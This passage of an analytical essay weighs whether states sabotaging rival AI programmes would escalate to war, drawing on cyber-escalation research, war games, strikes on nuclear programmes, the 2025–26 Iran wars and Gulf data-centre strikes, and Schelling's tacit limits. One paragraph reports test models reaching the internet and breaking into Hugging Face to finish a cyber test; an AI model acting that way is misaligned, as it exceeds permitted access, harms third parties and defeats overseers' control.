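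NotPetya was easier to tolerate because the companies outside Ukraine were accidental victims, most of them recovered within weeks, and nobody thought that Russia had gained a lasting advantage over the United States. Sabotage of a leading AI programme would be a deliberate attempt to change the balance of power. The victim might also feel unable to wait eight months to decide what to do.

### When the pattern could reverse

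Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that cyber operations can be calming in some situations and dangerous in others. In "Pressure Release", one of the four mechanisms they describe, states use cyberattacks in place of violence. These attacks seem less threatening because they are temporary and covert and do not cause casualties. The mechanism works in relative peace, or when both sides strongly want to limit the conflict, and they think it has been common since the Cold War ended in 1991.

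The other three mechanisms are less reassuring. In "Spark", tension in cyberspace leads to armed conflict. In "Pull Out the Big Guns", states already in a serious confrontation turn to their more damaging cyberweapons. In "Escalation Inversion", an acute crisis makes the features that had made cyberattacks calming escalatory instead. If war seems close, a state with secret access to an enemy's network has a reason to use it before the enemy finds it, and an intrusion that would have looked like spying a month earlier looks like the start of an attack. Healey and Jervis expect their findings to apply to the United States and China, and to other rivals such as India and Pakistan.

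This makes the timing of sabotage against AI programmes very important. An attack in a calm period, against a project years from completion, would probably benefit from pressure release. But MAIM's threat is meant for the moment when a rival seems about to gain a decisive advantage. A government that believed a rival was that close would already be in an acute crisis, and it would be attacking when the usual restraint was least reliable.

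Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran the same war game with 115 teams, 580 players in all, to test how people behave in crises of this kind. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirs up a revolt in a border region and claims it. In the second, the neighbour invades and readies its nuclear forces. Some teams had a cyberweapon that could probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, some learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them, some were in both situations and some were in neither.

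| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the cyberweapon, first scenario | Used the cyberweapon, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberweapon only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| A cyberweapon and a weakness | 38% | About 22% | 92% | 11% |
| A weakness only | 28% | None available | None available | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None available | None available | 0% |

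Having vulnerable nuclear forces tended to make players more cautious, although many strategists had feared that a state in that position would fire its weapons before losing them. Among players who had this weakness but no cyberweapon, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second thought it made them more cautious about nuclear weapons. Teams with a cyberweapon took greater risks. Schneider and colleagues had described the weapon and the weakness in almost the same uncertain language, but players tended to trust the weapon and play down the weakness. In the second scenario, a little over 30 per cent of the teams without a cyberweapon included one in their plans anyway.

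Having the cyberweapon also did little to limit teams to cyberattacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 relied on the cyberweapon, and 19 of those combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. A government that had hacked into a rival's data centre might likewise use that access as part of a larger attack, particularly if it doubted that a cyberattack alone would do enough damage.

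These results are also the closest thing to a test of MAIM's claim that mutual vulnerability produces restraint. In the first scenario, teams that were vulnerable used their cyberweapon about half as often as teams that were not. In the second, vulnerable teams used it slightly more often, some because they feared losing control of their own forces first. Mutual vulnerability seems to have restrained players when the stakes were moderate but not when they were very high.

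Some war-game teams protected themselves by automating their nuclear forces or giving launch authority to junior commanders. One team told those commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the only attack was a successful cyberattack on the command system. If a state with such orders kept some of its command software in an AI data centre, an attack intended to spoil a training run could set off a nuclear response that no leader had chosen.

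The difference between the nuclear figures of 21 and 11 per cent could easily be chance, because only 9 per cent of the games in the second scenario involved nuclear use, which means ten teams at most. About 71 per cent of the players were American, no opponent reacted to their plans, and Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyberweapon stronger than any that is likely to exist. The contrast between how players treated their own weapon and their own weakness is more reliable, because it also appears in their written plans and surveys.

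### Games about an AI race

None of those players was fighting over AI. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build extremely powerful AI, is closer to the subject. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games played from 2020 to 2024. Usually 8 to 12 people played the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance.

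Players used cyberattacks freely from the start, to steal research and sometimes to sabotage it, but these early attacks rarely ended the race. The last turns were more dangerous because, in quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to keep it from finishing, often with a cyberattack. Some games ended in open military conflict, and a few involved nuclear weapons. Agreements to slow down or build the technology jointly were rare, and players often broke them.

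Abecassis saw a stable dynamic in his own exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. In his essay for MIRI, he adds that he had yet to see spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in a game, though he accepts that his sample is limited. Gruetzemacher and colleagues likewise report in a preprint that disruptions to the chip supply slowed progress without stopping it, and that they caused instability.

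The two accounts are consistent if the danger depends on when the sabotage happens. In the middle of a race, each side can absorb a setback and expect another chance. Near the end, a losing player expects no later turn in which to recover, so delaying its rival is no longer enough and open force becomes more attractive. Healey and Jervis describe much the same reversal.

Part of it may come from the game's rules, however. Players know which turn is the last, and nobody can punish them after it. Real governments do not know whether or when a race will end, and they would have to deal with the consequences of bombing a data centre. The game also counts military and cyber power towards victory, which encourages players to build them up. But leaders who believed that superintelligence would give its owner permanent control might see its completion as a last turn too.

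The person running such a game also has a lot of influence. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. That may be a sensible judgment, but the moderator made it rather than the Chinese team. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge similar problems. The three facilitators whose memories they rely on had helped design the game, and written records existed for only 17 of the 43 games.

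RAND's exercises offer more evidence about why officials might begin a conflict than about how it would unfold. RAND has run hundreds of simulations about the arrival of AGI, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. In six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants advised the American president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company reported that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for government support.

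Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to hinder its progress or speed up America's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. How seriously participants considered measures that could undermine stability in a crisis also depended on how much advantage they thought the first country to build AGI would gain. Those who expected a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant cutting short the government's usual procedures. This supports Burdette and Demelash's argument that the risk of attack depends on what leaders believe about AGI. It also suggests that the leaders most inclined to attack would spend the least time checking the evidence.

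No one in these runs played a Chinese government that could respond, so they cannot show whether an American attack would have stayed limited. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a private crisis simulation, which Swaine helped to organise, where the American team thought it was signalling restraint but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. If the Chinese team could misread an attempt at restraint, an actual attack on an AI programme would be even harder to present as limited.

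*Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a July 2026 war game about a Taiwan crisis in 2027. Members of two House committees played the United States, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations played China. The two sides divided their resources among ten targets, half of them traditional, such as ports and railways, and half connected with AI. The agent began by disrupting West Coast ports for three to five days. When the Americans strengthened their defences, it turned to logistics software and then to the data that AI planning tools relied on.

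Red Kraken was about slowing American forces rather than stopping AI development, but the same intrusion could serve either purpose. In a crisis over Taiwan, American officials who found Chinese hackers in a company's AI systems would have good reason to suspect an attempt to delay the military, even if the hackers were targeting only a training run. The exercise does not show how Washington would have responded, because it scored who won each target and not the risk of escalation. CSIS recommends that later games include that risk.

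Games like these are most useful for finding problems that planners have missed. They show that informed people will sabotage a rival's AI programme when the rules allow it, and that some will go on to use force. They are not evidence of how often real governments would do either, because players lose nothing when a simulated city is destroyed, and many of them signed up because they already thought AI was dangerous.

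### Vital programmes and AI attackers

The historical record is based on real decisions, but it lacks the most relevant case. An essay for the Institute for Defense Analyses points out that no one has experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers, and it therefore warns policymakers against counting on cyberattacks to calm such a crisis.

A long peaceful record can also give false confidence. If 300 cyber operations between rivals had all passed without war, and each carried the same risk, a statistician could be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below about 1 per cent per operation. But if only five of them did damage comparable to disabling a leading AI data centre, those five would show only, at the same confidence level, that the risk from an attack that severe was below about 45 per cent. The real risk is probably much lower, since surveys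 and war games also suggest restraint, but the many minor incidents contribute very little to the estimate.

Covertly degrading one training run, in a calm period and without harming bystanders, resembles many operations that governments have tolerated, so it would probably not lead to military retaliation. A cyberattack that wrecked a whole data centre during a crisis, when the owner considered the project vital, has almost no precedent. People might still see it as less serious than a missile strike, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

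AI agents that can run cyber operations on their own may weaken some of the old restraints. Borghard and Lonergan's argument depends partly on cyberweapons being slow to prepare and victims often having none available. Agents that find weaknesses quickly would give more victims a way to retaliate. This could help keep a conflict digital, because a government with a suitable cyberweapon has less need to use a missile. But it could also produce many more exchanges, each with some chance of going wrong, and leave less of the breathing room that Lonergan and Lonergan value.

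The agents may also attack without orders. CSIS recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their cyber abilities got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, to complete the test. Both companies were American, but a similar break-in at a Chinese laboratory could have looked like sabotage ordered by Washington.

RAND explored a similar confusion in its Robot Insurgency scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a companion to the Two Moonshots report, describes four runs in which participants faced a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. Their preferred responses depended heavily on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and were incompatible with one another. In the scenario, investigators traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents only about a week later, and by then a real government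 might already have retaliated against China.

Researchers also don't know how AI systems would behave if governments let them choose a response. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players play two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows what makes such systems escalate. Until researchers know, the restraint that human players and survey respondents have shown is weak evidence about a conflict in which AI agents make some of the decisions.

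Growing military use of AI could affect escalation more than the agents' behaviour does. Lonergan and Lonergan found that cyber operations might cause inadvertent escalation only under narrow conditions, chiefly when they threaten nuclear command systems. But surveillance networks are becoming more closely tied to AI, as Schneider discussed in May 2026 on the podcast Horns of a Dilemma. If armed forces come to depend on the models and data centres that a rival wants to disable, those conditions will apply to many more attacks on AI programmes.

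## What followed strikes on nuclear programmes and data centres

Nobody has publicly documented an attack by one state meant to stop another's AI programme, so the closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. Most of these were preventive. The attackers feared that a rival would get a weapon that permanently changed what it could demand, and a state attacking an AI programme would fear something similar. Attacks made outside an existing war usually did not start one. But while the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 with few immediate consequences, the two countries have been at war since February 2026.

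### When states strike, and how much time they gain

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. It found that states were more likely to do either if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two governments wanted different things in foreign policy. Researchers who reran the calculation with the original data got the same estimate for past fighting. The United States and China fought each other in Korea and disagree about much of foreign policy, so an American attack on a Chinese programme would fit the pattern fairly well. A Chinese attack on an American programme would fit less well, because the target would be a democracy.

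Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter states. But their data count governments that only considered a strike along with those that carried one out, so a government that cancelled its plans for fear of retaliation would still be included. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a later survey of the same history, Fuhrmann concluded that the United States refrained from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. Fear of retaliation may therefore stop some governments from ordering an attack, even if it does little to stop them from planning one.

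The two scholars also examined what 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 had achieved. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because they often missed or because the attacker didn't know where the important sites were. In November 1943, for example, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, and set production back by a few months. In the 1991 Gulf War, some Iraqi nuclear sites escaped damage because the United States did not know they existed.

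The attacks that delayed nuclear programmes the longest came well before the target was close to a bomb. They also had the weakest legal justification and the greatest risk of condemnation. Anyone attacking an AI programme would face the same choice between acting early on poor evidence and acting too late. MAIM's threat applies mainly to the late stage.

In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer gives one reason why attacks late in a nuclear programme work poorly. She argues that a state at the start of nuclear research may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, or find that nobody will sell it the parts. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster, and its scientists and officials have a career interest in doing so. An attack may even persuade it to build the bomb it had been hesitating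 over. The leading American and Chinese AI companies are at the advanced end of this range because they already know how to train frontier models and have enormous investments to protect.

### Three attacks that started no war

The five best-known attacks of the past half-century differ a lot in how narrow they were.

| Attack | Aim | Damage | Delay | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Destroy one reactor | The reactor; 11 deaths | Disputed | None at the time |
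| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Destroy one unfinished reactor | The reactor | Apparently permanent | None |
| Stuxnet, Iran, exposed in 2010 | Slow uranium enrichment in secret | About 1,000 centrifuges | Probably months | Probably cyberattacks on American banks |
| Iran, June 2025 | For the US, three nuclear sites; for Israel, also missiles and commanders | Severe at the three sites, but much of the uranium probably survived | One to two years, according to the Pentagon | Missiles at Israel, then a signalled strike on an American base |
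| Iran, from February 2026 | Missiles, navy, allied militias, nuclear programme and government | Iran's supreme leader and many officials; thousands of casualties | Unclear | Attacks across the Gulf and closure of the Strait of Hormuz |

Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful use, and international inspectors were monitoring it. Iraq did not retaliate, but it had been fighting Iran since September 1980 and was poorly placed to fight a second war. Iranian jets had also bombed the reactor early in that war, causing minor damage. According to Fuhrmann, Libya wanted to avenge the Israeli raid by attacking Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union showed much interest in helping. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona ten years after the raid, during the Gulf War, but they missed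 by a long way.

Iraq's more important response was inside its own nuclear programme. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources to argue that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The earlier work had been drifting, and The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, which summarises her evidence, quotes her description of the political momentum behind a weapons option as "inconsistent at best". The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs and was meant to give Iraqi scientists experience they could use later. After the raid, Saddam Hussein's government became much more determined to get a nuclear weapon, and by 1991 Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build one.

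Braut-Hegghammer also found that the raid forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, which supports the raid's defenders. Saddam might eventually have wanted a bomb anyway, and a working reactor might have got him one sooner, but nobody can settle that. The raid did not lead to a wider military conflict, but it may have made the danger worse. An attack on an AI company could have a similar effect if the victim's government responded by turning a commercial project into a secret military one, with better protection and less concern for safety.

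The Syrian case turned out better for the attacker. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor at al Kibar, which Syria was building with North Korean help. Bush refused, and wrote in his memoir that he had expected "severe blowback" from a strike without warning or announced justification. Israel bombed the reactor itself in September 2007, and the blowback Bush had expected did not happen. Syria bulldozed the remains, few foreign leaders complained, and Syria is not known to have built another reactor.

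Secrecy probably did a great deal to prevent retaliation. Israel did not confirm the attack until 2018, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor. President Assad could avoid retaliating because nobody had publicly humiliated him, and retaliation would have drawn attention to what Israel had bombed. The owner of an ordinary AI data centre would have nothing shameful to hide, and its customers and staff would notice its destruction. Silence seems much more plausible after covert sabotage of a project that the victim was keeping secret, or that broke an agreement it had signed.

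Stuxnet is the model for covert sabotage in the MAIM proposal. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have created it, though neither has officially said so. It destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, perhaps a tenth of those installed. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. No war followed, but hackers working for Iran attacked the websites of large American banks from 2011 to 2013, and in 2012 malicious software wiped tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Arabia's national oil company. Many analysts saw these attacks as at least partly a response to Stuxnet.

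If they were right, the conflict stayed digital but spread beyond nuclear programmes. Iran had no obvious way to sabotage American centrifuges, so it went after companies it could reach. A country with a weak AI programme would be in much the same position if a country with a stronger one ruined its training run. Stuxnet was also part of a larger campaign, during which Israel assassinated several Iranian nuclear scientists, so its peaceful outcome is imperfect evidence of what would follow a single narrow attack.

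### Twelve days in June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for the first time in nearly 20 years. Israel attacked the next day, and its campaign was broad from the start. It bombed missile bases as well as nuclear sites, and killed military commanders and nuclear scientists. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities. On 22 June the United States joined in, bombing the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

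The American part of the war was much closer to a narrow attack. It lasted one night, and Washington immediately named the three sites it had hit. The defence secretary said the mission was not about regime change, although Trump asked online the same day why there shouldn't be a change of regime.

Iran's response to the American bombing is probably the best example of a victim showing that it wants to stop. On 23 June it fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, after giving the United States and Qatar enough warning to prepare, and nobody died. Iran said it had used as many missiles as the United States had dropped bombs, presenting the exchange as even. Trump publicly thanked Iran for the warning, and a ceasefire between Israel and Iran began the next day.

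Several conditions made this possible. The United States had announced the attack, so Iran knew who was responsible. It also knew what had been hit and with how many bombs. It had intermediaries who could pass on a warning and, after ten days of Israeli bombing, good reasons to want the war to end. The victim of covert sabotage would have trouble matching the damage, or even choosing whom to warn. The secrecy that MAIM's lower stages rely on has the drawback of making a signalled reply harder to arrange. Iran fired its missiles at Qatari territory, although its dispute was not with Qatar.

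A leaked early American assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, and the Pentagon later put the delay at one to two years. Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and reports soon suggested that much of it was in an underground facility that the bombing had not damaged. Iran let inspectors into the unbombed sites but not the ones the United States had struck, so the attackers knew less about the most worrying parts of the programme than before the strikes.

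### The war that began on 28 February 2026

The lull in fighting lasted eight months. On the first day of the new war, Ward (2026) reported for Reuters that the United States and Israel had repeatedly warned they would strike again if Iran pressed ahead with its nuclear and missile programmes.

President Trump announced aims that went far beyond Iran's nuclear programme. In an address whose full text CTV News published, he said American forces would destroy Iran's missiles and missile industry, annihilate its navy, stop its allied militias from attacking others, and ensure that it never got a nuclear weapon. He told Iran's armed forces to lay down their weapons or die, and told the Iranian public to take over the government when the bombing was finished. By April, an official account from the US Air Force's Air University gave a shorter list of targets: missiles and missile production, the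 navy and other security infrastructure, and nuclear weapons. It did not mention overthrowing the government. But the opening strikes had killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his successors had little reason to think that the attackers would settle for less than the end of the regime.

Trump expected the campaign to last four to five weeks but said it could go on longer, according to ARY News' *Ordered Iran strikes to thwart Tehran's nuclear, missile programs*. Iran had carefully limited its earlier reply, but this time it attacked Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain then attacked Iran. Within weeks the conflict had spread to more countries and grown more intense, and the fuel crisis had reached countries that had no part in it.

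After a ceasefire in April, the United States and Iran agreed to a memorandum in June. According to the Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), it required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium in return for waivers of American sanctions, and the two sides were to keep negotiating about the nuclear programme. Within days they were attacking each other again. RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says* reported that they then agreed to stop. That agreement collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships.

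The war was still going on in early December. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described stalled talks, continuing strikes by both sides, an American naval blockade, and six incidents involving tankers in three days. The fighting was less intense than in the first weeks, but The Jerusalem Post's *Strait of Hormuz fighting hits highest level since summer* reported that fighting around the strait had reached its highest level since the summer and that the United States had lost 69 drones since February.

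Some evidence suggests that this war grew out of the limits of the 2025 strikes. Trump said that Iran had tried to rebuild the nuclear programme he claimed to have obliterated. The enriched uranium was still there, inspectors could not see the bombed sites, and both attackers had publicly threatened to strike again. This fits the expectation that a strike only delays a programme.

The nuclear programme only partly explains the war with Iran. In January the Iranian government had killed thousands of protesters, and Trump had promised the protesters help. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, lobbied Trump for a joint attack aimed at Iran's leadership while Iran's allied militias were unusually weak. Negotiators were still discussing a nuclear settlement in Geneva two days before the war. In April Trump said he did not care about the enriched uranium, because it was so far underground.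 Even if the 2025 strikes had destroyed all of it, Iran would still have had its missiles, its navy and a government that the attackers wanted to remove.

The unresolved nuclear dispute therefore looks like one cause among several. It gave the attackers a public justification and a reason to think that waiting was risky, while the scale of the war came from older quarrels. The mild ending of the 2025 war may also have contributed, if it persuaded Washington that bombing Iran carried fairly little risk. Nobody has shown that it did, but the pattern would be worrying for AI, because a first attack that stays limited might make leaders overconfident about a second.

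In September 2025, before any of this happened, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in AI Frontiers that MAIM was analogous to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". Three months after a short war with a quick ceasefire, the comparison suggested that a state could hold back a rival's programme by force, for years if necessary, without much else going wrong.

The later war supports part of their argument, the claim that powerful states will act to stop an enemy from acquiring a decisive weapon, because the United States did act. But the war is also a strong reason not to use Iran as an example of a conflict that stayed limited. Iran's programme had several of the safeguards that MAIM's supporters want. Inspectors had worked there for years, a 2015 agreement had set numerical limits until the United States withdrew from it in 2018, and everybody knew that the United States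 and Israel considered an Iranian bomb unacceptable. No AI programme has red lines or inspections nearly as well developed.

Force helped bring about a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its uranium, which gives some support to the hope that deterrence will lead to cooperation. Six months later, though, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told a Qatari television station that the Americans had repeatedly betrayed negotiations by attacking in the middle of them. "There is no trust," he said, although he added that diplomacy was still possible. A government that expects an attack during talks will have little interest in letting inspectors see its data centres.

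MAIM's supporters can fairly object that Iran could never have done the same to the United States. MAIM is supposed to be mutual, and an American president would think harder about widening a conflict with a country that could disable American data centres. That ability makes a wider war between the United States and China less likely to start, but it would also make such a war far more destructive.

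### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the second day of the war, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone came down near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Georgia Tech (2026) calls this the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centres during a war.

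Amazon said the strikes had damaged the buildings and cut off power, and that water used to fight the fires had caused more damage. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reported that Amazon was still working to restore the UAE sites late on 3 March, nearly three days after the attack. The disruption was local, unlike that from software faults at AWS, which have caused failures around the world. Amazon spreads its services over groups of data centres so that others can take over if one fails. It advised customers to move their work to other regions.

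A dispersed cloud service can keep running after losing two buildings, which is mildly encouraging for those who want to make AI infrastructure resilient. A frontier training run would be harder to move because it needs so many chips working closely together.

Iran gave a military reason for the strikes. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, quotes a statement from the Fars news agency that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American armed forces use Amazon's cloud service, AWS, including to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence tasks. But American rules normally require government and military data to stay in the United States or on military bases, so it is doubtful that these buildings held any. Kahn reports that it is not publicly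 known whether the strikes affected American military computing.

*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defence institute RUSI, judges it highly likely that Iran chose the UAE sites deliberately, but very unlikely that Iran knew whether they did any military work. It suggests that Iran wanted to frighten foreign investors away from the Gulf, disrupt daily life, and perhaps learn from what stopped working. The Georgia Tech article is more cautious. Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and some also struck airports and hotels. The data centres were large, fragile and without air defences of their own, so Iran may have hit them mainly because they were easy targets.

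It is hard to identify any reply specifically to the data-centre strikes. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a Tehran data centre belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. This may have been retaliation in kind, but the United States and Israel were already bombing a wide range of Iranian targets, and no published evidence connects this strike to Iran's attacks on data centres. Iran continued to target American technology companies. On 31 March its state media threatened several, including Microsoft, Google and the chip designer Nvidia. On 1 April the Financial Times reported another drone strike on an Amazon site in Bahrain, and on 2 April Iranian media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai.

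These attacks do not show whether a strike on an AI programme could stay limited, because the sites were commercial, the war had already begun, and Iran was not trying to stop anybody from developing advanced AI. A drone attack on an American company's data centre would be a major crisis in peacetime, but in March 2026 it was one event among hundreds. The attacks do show that data centres will be targets in a general war whatever they are used for, and that they can draw in their host countries. This matters for the Gulf because American companies are building a site in Abu Dhabi that would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. China might be tempted to attack such a site if it wanted to retaliate for sabotage without attacking American soil.

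### The strikes that governments decided against

Neither the strike on Osirak nor the one on al Kibar led to war, but two cases are too few to show that the risk is low. In a 2011 policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer counts only three attacks that singled out nuclear facilities, and one of those was the wartime campaign in Norway. If the other two were a fair sample, we could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the risk of war from such a strike is below about 78 per cent.

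The strikes that went ahead were also an unrepresentative sample. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each had one main facility whose loss would cripple the programme, and neither was about to build a weapon. Governments tended to hold back where an attack looked more dangerous. Indira Gandhi approved plans to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but India called off the raid at the last minute, and Fuhrmann thinks it would quite possibly have led to war. In 1994 the United States was ready to risk a war over North Korea's nuclear programme, until the two governments reached a deal.

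Suppose governments consider 20 strikes, ten with a 10 per cent chance of starting a war and ten with a 50 per cent chance. If they carry out only the safer ten, historians will find about one war for every ten strikes, although the average risk across all 20 was 30 per cent. A government that thought a rival would soon use AI to dominate it might carry out one of the more dangerous strikes, and the historical average would then understate the risk of war.

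The US decision not to attack China's nuclear programme is the closest parallel to an AI race between great powers. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and his officials considered options including sending Taiwanese saboteurs and using tactical nuclear weapons against the facilities. In 1963 his envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study later argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power much, and that bombing the sites would only delay it. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers concluded that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one the following month.

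The consequences were much milder than Kennedy had feared. China did not use its new weapon to overrun Asia, and an American president visited Beijing within eight years. The case supports the view of Mazarr and others that leaders overestimate how much a single technology will change. But it also depended on the officials of 1964 being right that the bomb would make little immediate difference. They could compare China's first device with the large nuclear arsenal the United States already had. Leaders facing a rival's superintelligence would have no such experience, and might not have a superintelligence of their own.

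No country has launched a preventive strike on another with a comparable nuclear arsenal. Some Americans called for one against the Soviet Union early in the Cold War, but their government did not carry it out. The closest case was in 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border and the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking China's nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union was far stronger, and China had only a small arsenal, but the Soviets did not attack. A Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such a strike, and the Chinese government learned that the Soviets were considering one. China agreed to border talks that autumn and went on building nuclear weapons.

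## Which limits both sides could recognise and keep

The fighting between the Soviet Union and China in 1969 stayed close to their border, although they had no agreement to keep it there. Enemies often avoid attacking certain places or using certain weapons in this way, each relying on the other to do the same. The United States and China have no treaty on attacks against AI programmes, so any limits on a conflict over those programmes would probably be unwritten too.

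### How enemies settle on a limit without talking

The best-known account of unwritten limits is Schelling's *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (1957), which starts with people who want to cooperate but can't talk. Schelling asked 42 people to name heads or tails, knowing they would win a prize only if a partner gave the same answer, and 36 said heads. When he asked people where and when they would try to meet somebody in New York without a plan, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Each person can expect the other to think of noon, even though it is no better a time to meet than 11.40.

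Enemies face a similar problem, except that each would prefer a limit that suits its own side. Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* summarises Schelling's view that the moves in a limited war are a form of bargaining, partly about how to fight the war itself. If one side spares something, the other may do the same. They cannot discuss details through such moves, so they need a limit that both would think of.

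A good limit marks a difference in kind, not just in degree. One of Schelling's examples was poison gas, which Britain, Germany and the United States did not use against each other on the battlefields of the Second World War, despite having large stocks. Enemies can understand a ban on all gas without having it explained. A rule that allowed a little would raise questions about how much, where and against whom, which they could not settle by example.

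Limits of degree also tend to creep upwards. Suppose two governments tacitly agree to do each other equal harm, and country B delays A's AI programme by three months. A overestimates the delay by half, so it delays B's programme by four and a half months in reply. If both sides keep overestimating by half, the next attack delays A by nearly seven months, and the fifth reply causes a delay of almost two years, though neither government meant to escalate. A rule against explosives would not creep in this way, because both sides can tell whether there was an explosion.

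Even a clear limit will last only if each side expects the other to observe it. Suppose each government loses 2 units if both observe the limit and 10 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that government loses 5 and its rival loses 14. A government then does better by observing the limit only if it thinks its rival is more than 57 per cent likely to do the same. At 80 per cent, its average loss is 4.4 if it observes the limit and 6 if it breaks it. At 50 per cent, the losses are 8 and 7.5, so the government breaks the limit even though it would prefer that both sides kept it. One ambiguous incident could lower its estimate that far, even if neither side's preferences had changed.

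### What held in Korea, and what failed

Schelling returned to the subject in *Arms and Influence* (1966), where his main case is the Korean War of 1950–53. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* reproduces his list of what each side spared. The United States did not bomb China or use nuclear weapons. The communist forces did not attack American bases in Japan or bomb anything in South Korea, including the vital port of Pusan, and they attacked American ships at sea only with guns on the shore.

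The Yalu River, which separates China from North Korea, marked the edge of China's sanctuary. The United States observed this line so strictly that in November 1950 its commanders had orders to bomb only the Korean ends of the bridges across the river. But a limit is much easier to keep if breaking it would gain little, and this was true of some of the restraint on both sides. The communist air forces had little ability to bomb Pusan or Japan, and the United States wanted to keep its nuclear weapons for a possible war in Europe.

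The 38th parallel, the old boundary between North and South Korea, was as conspicuous as the Yalu, but it failed as a limit because American leaders didn't believe China would fight over it. China's premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador in early October 1950 that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel. American officials distrusted the ambassador and thought the warning was a bluff. American troops crossed within days, and in late November a Chinese army of about 300,000 drove them back.

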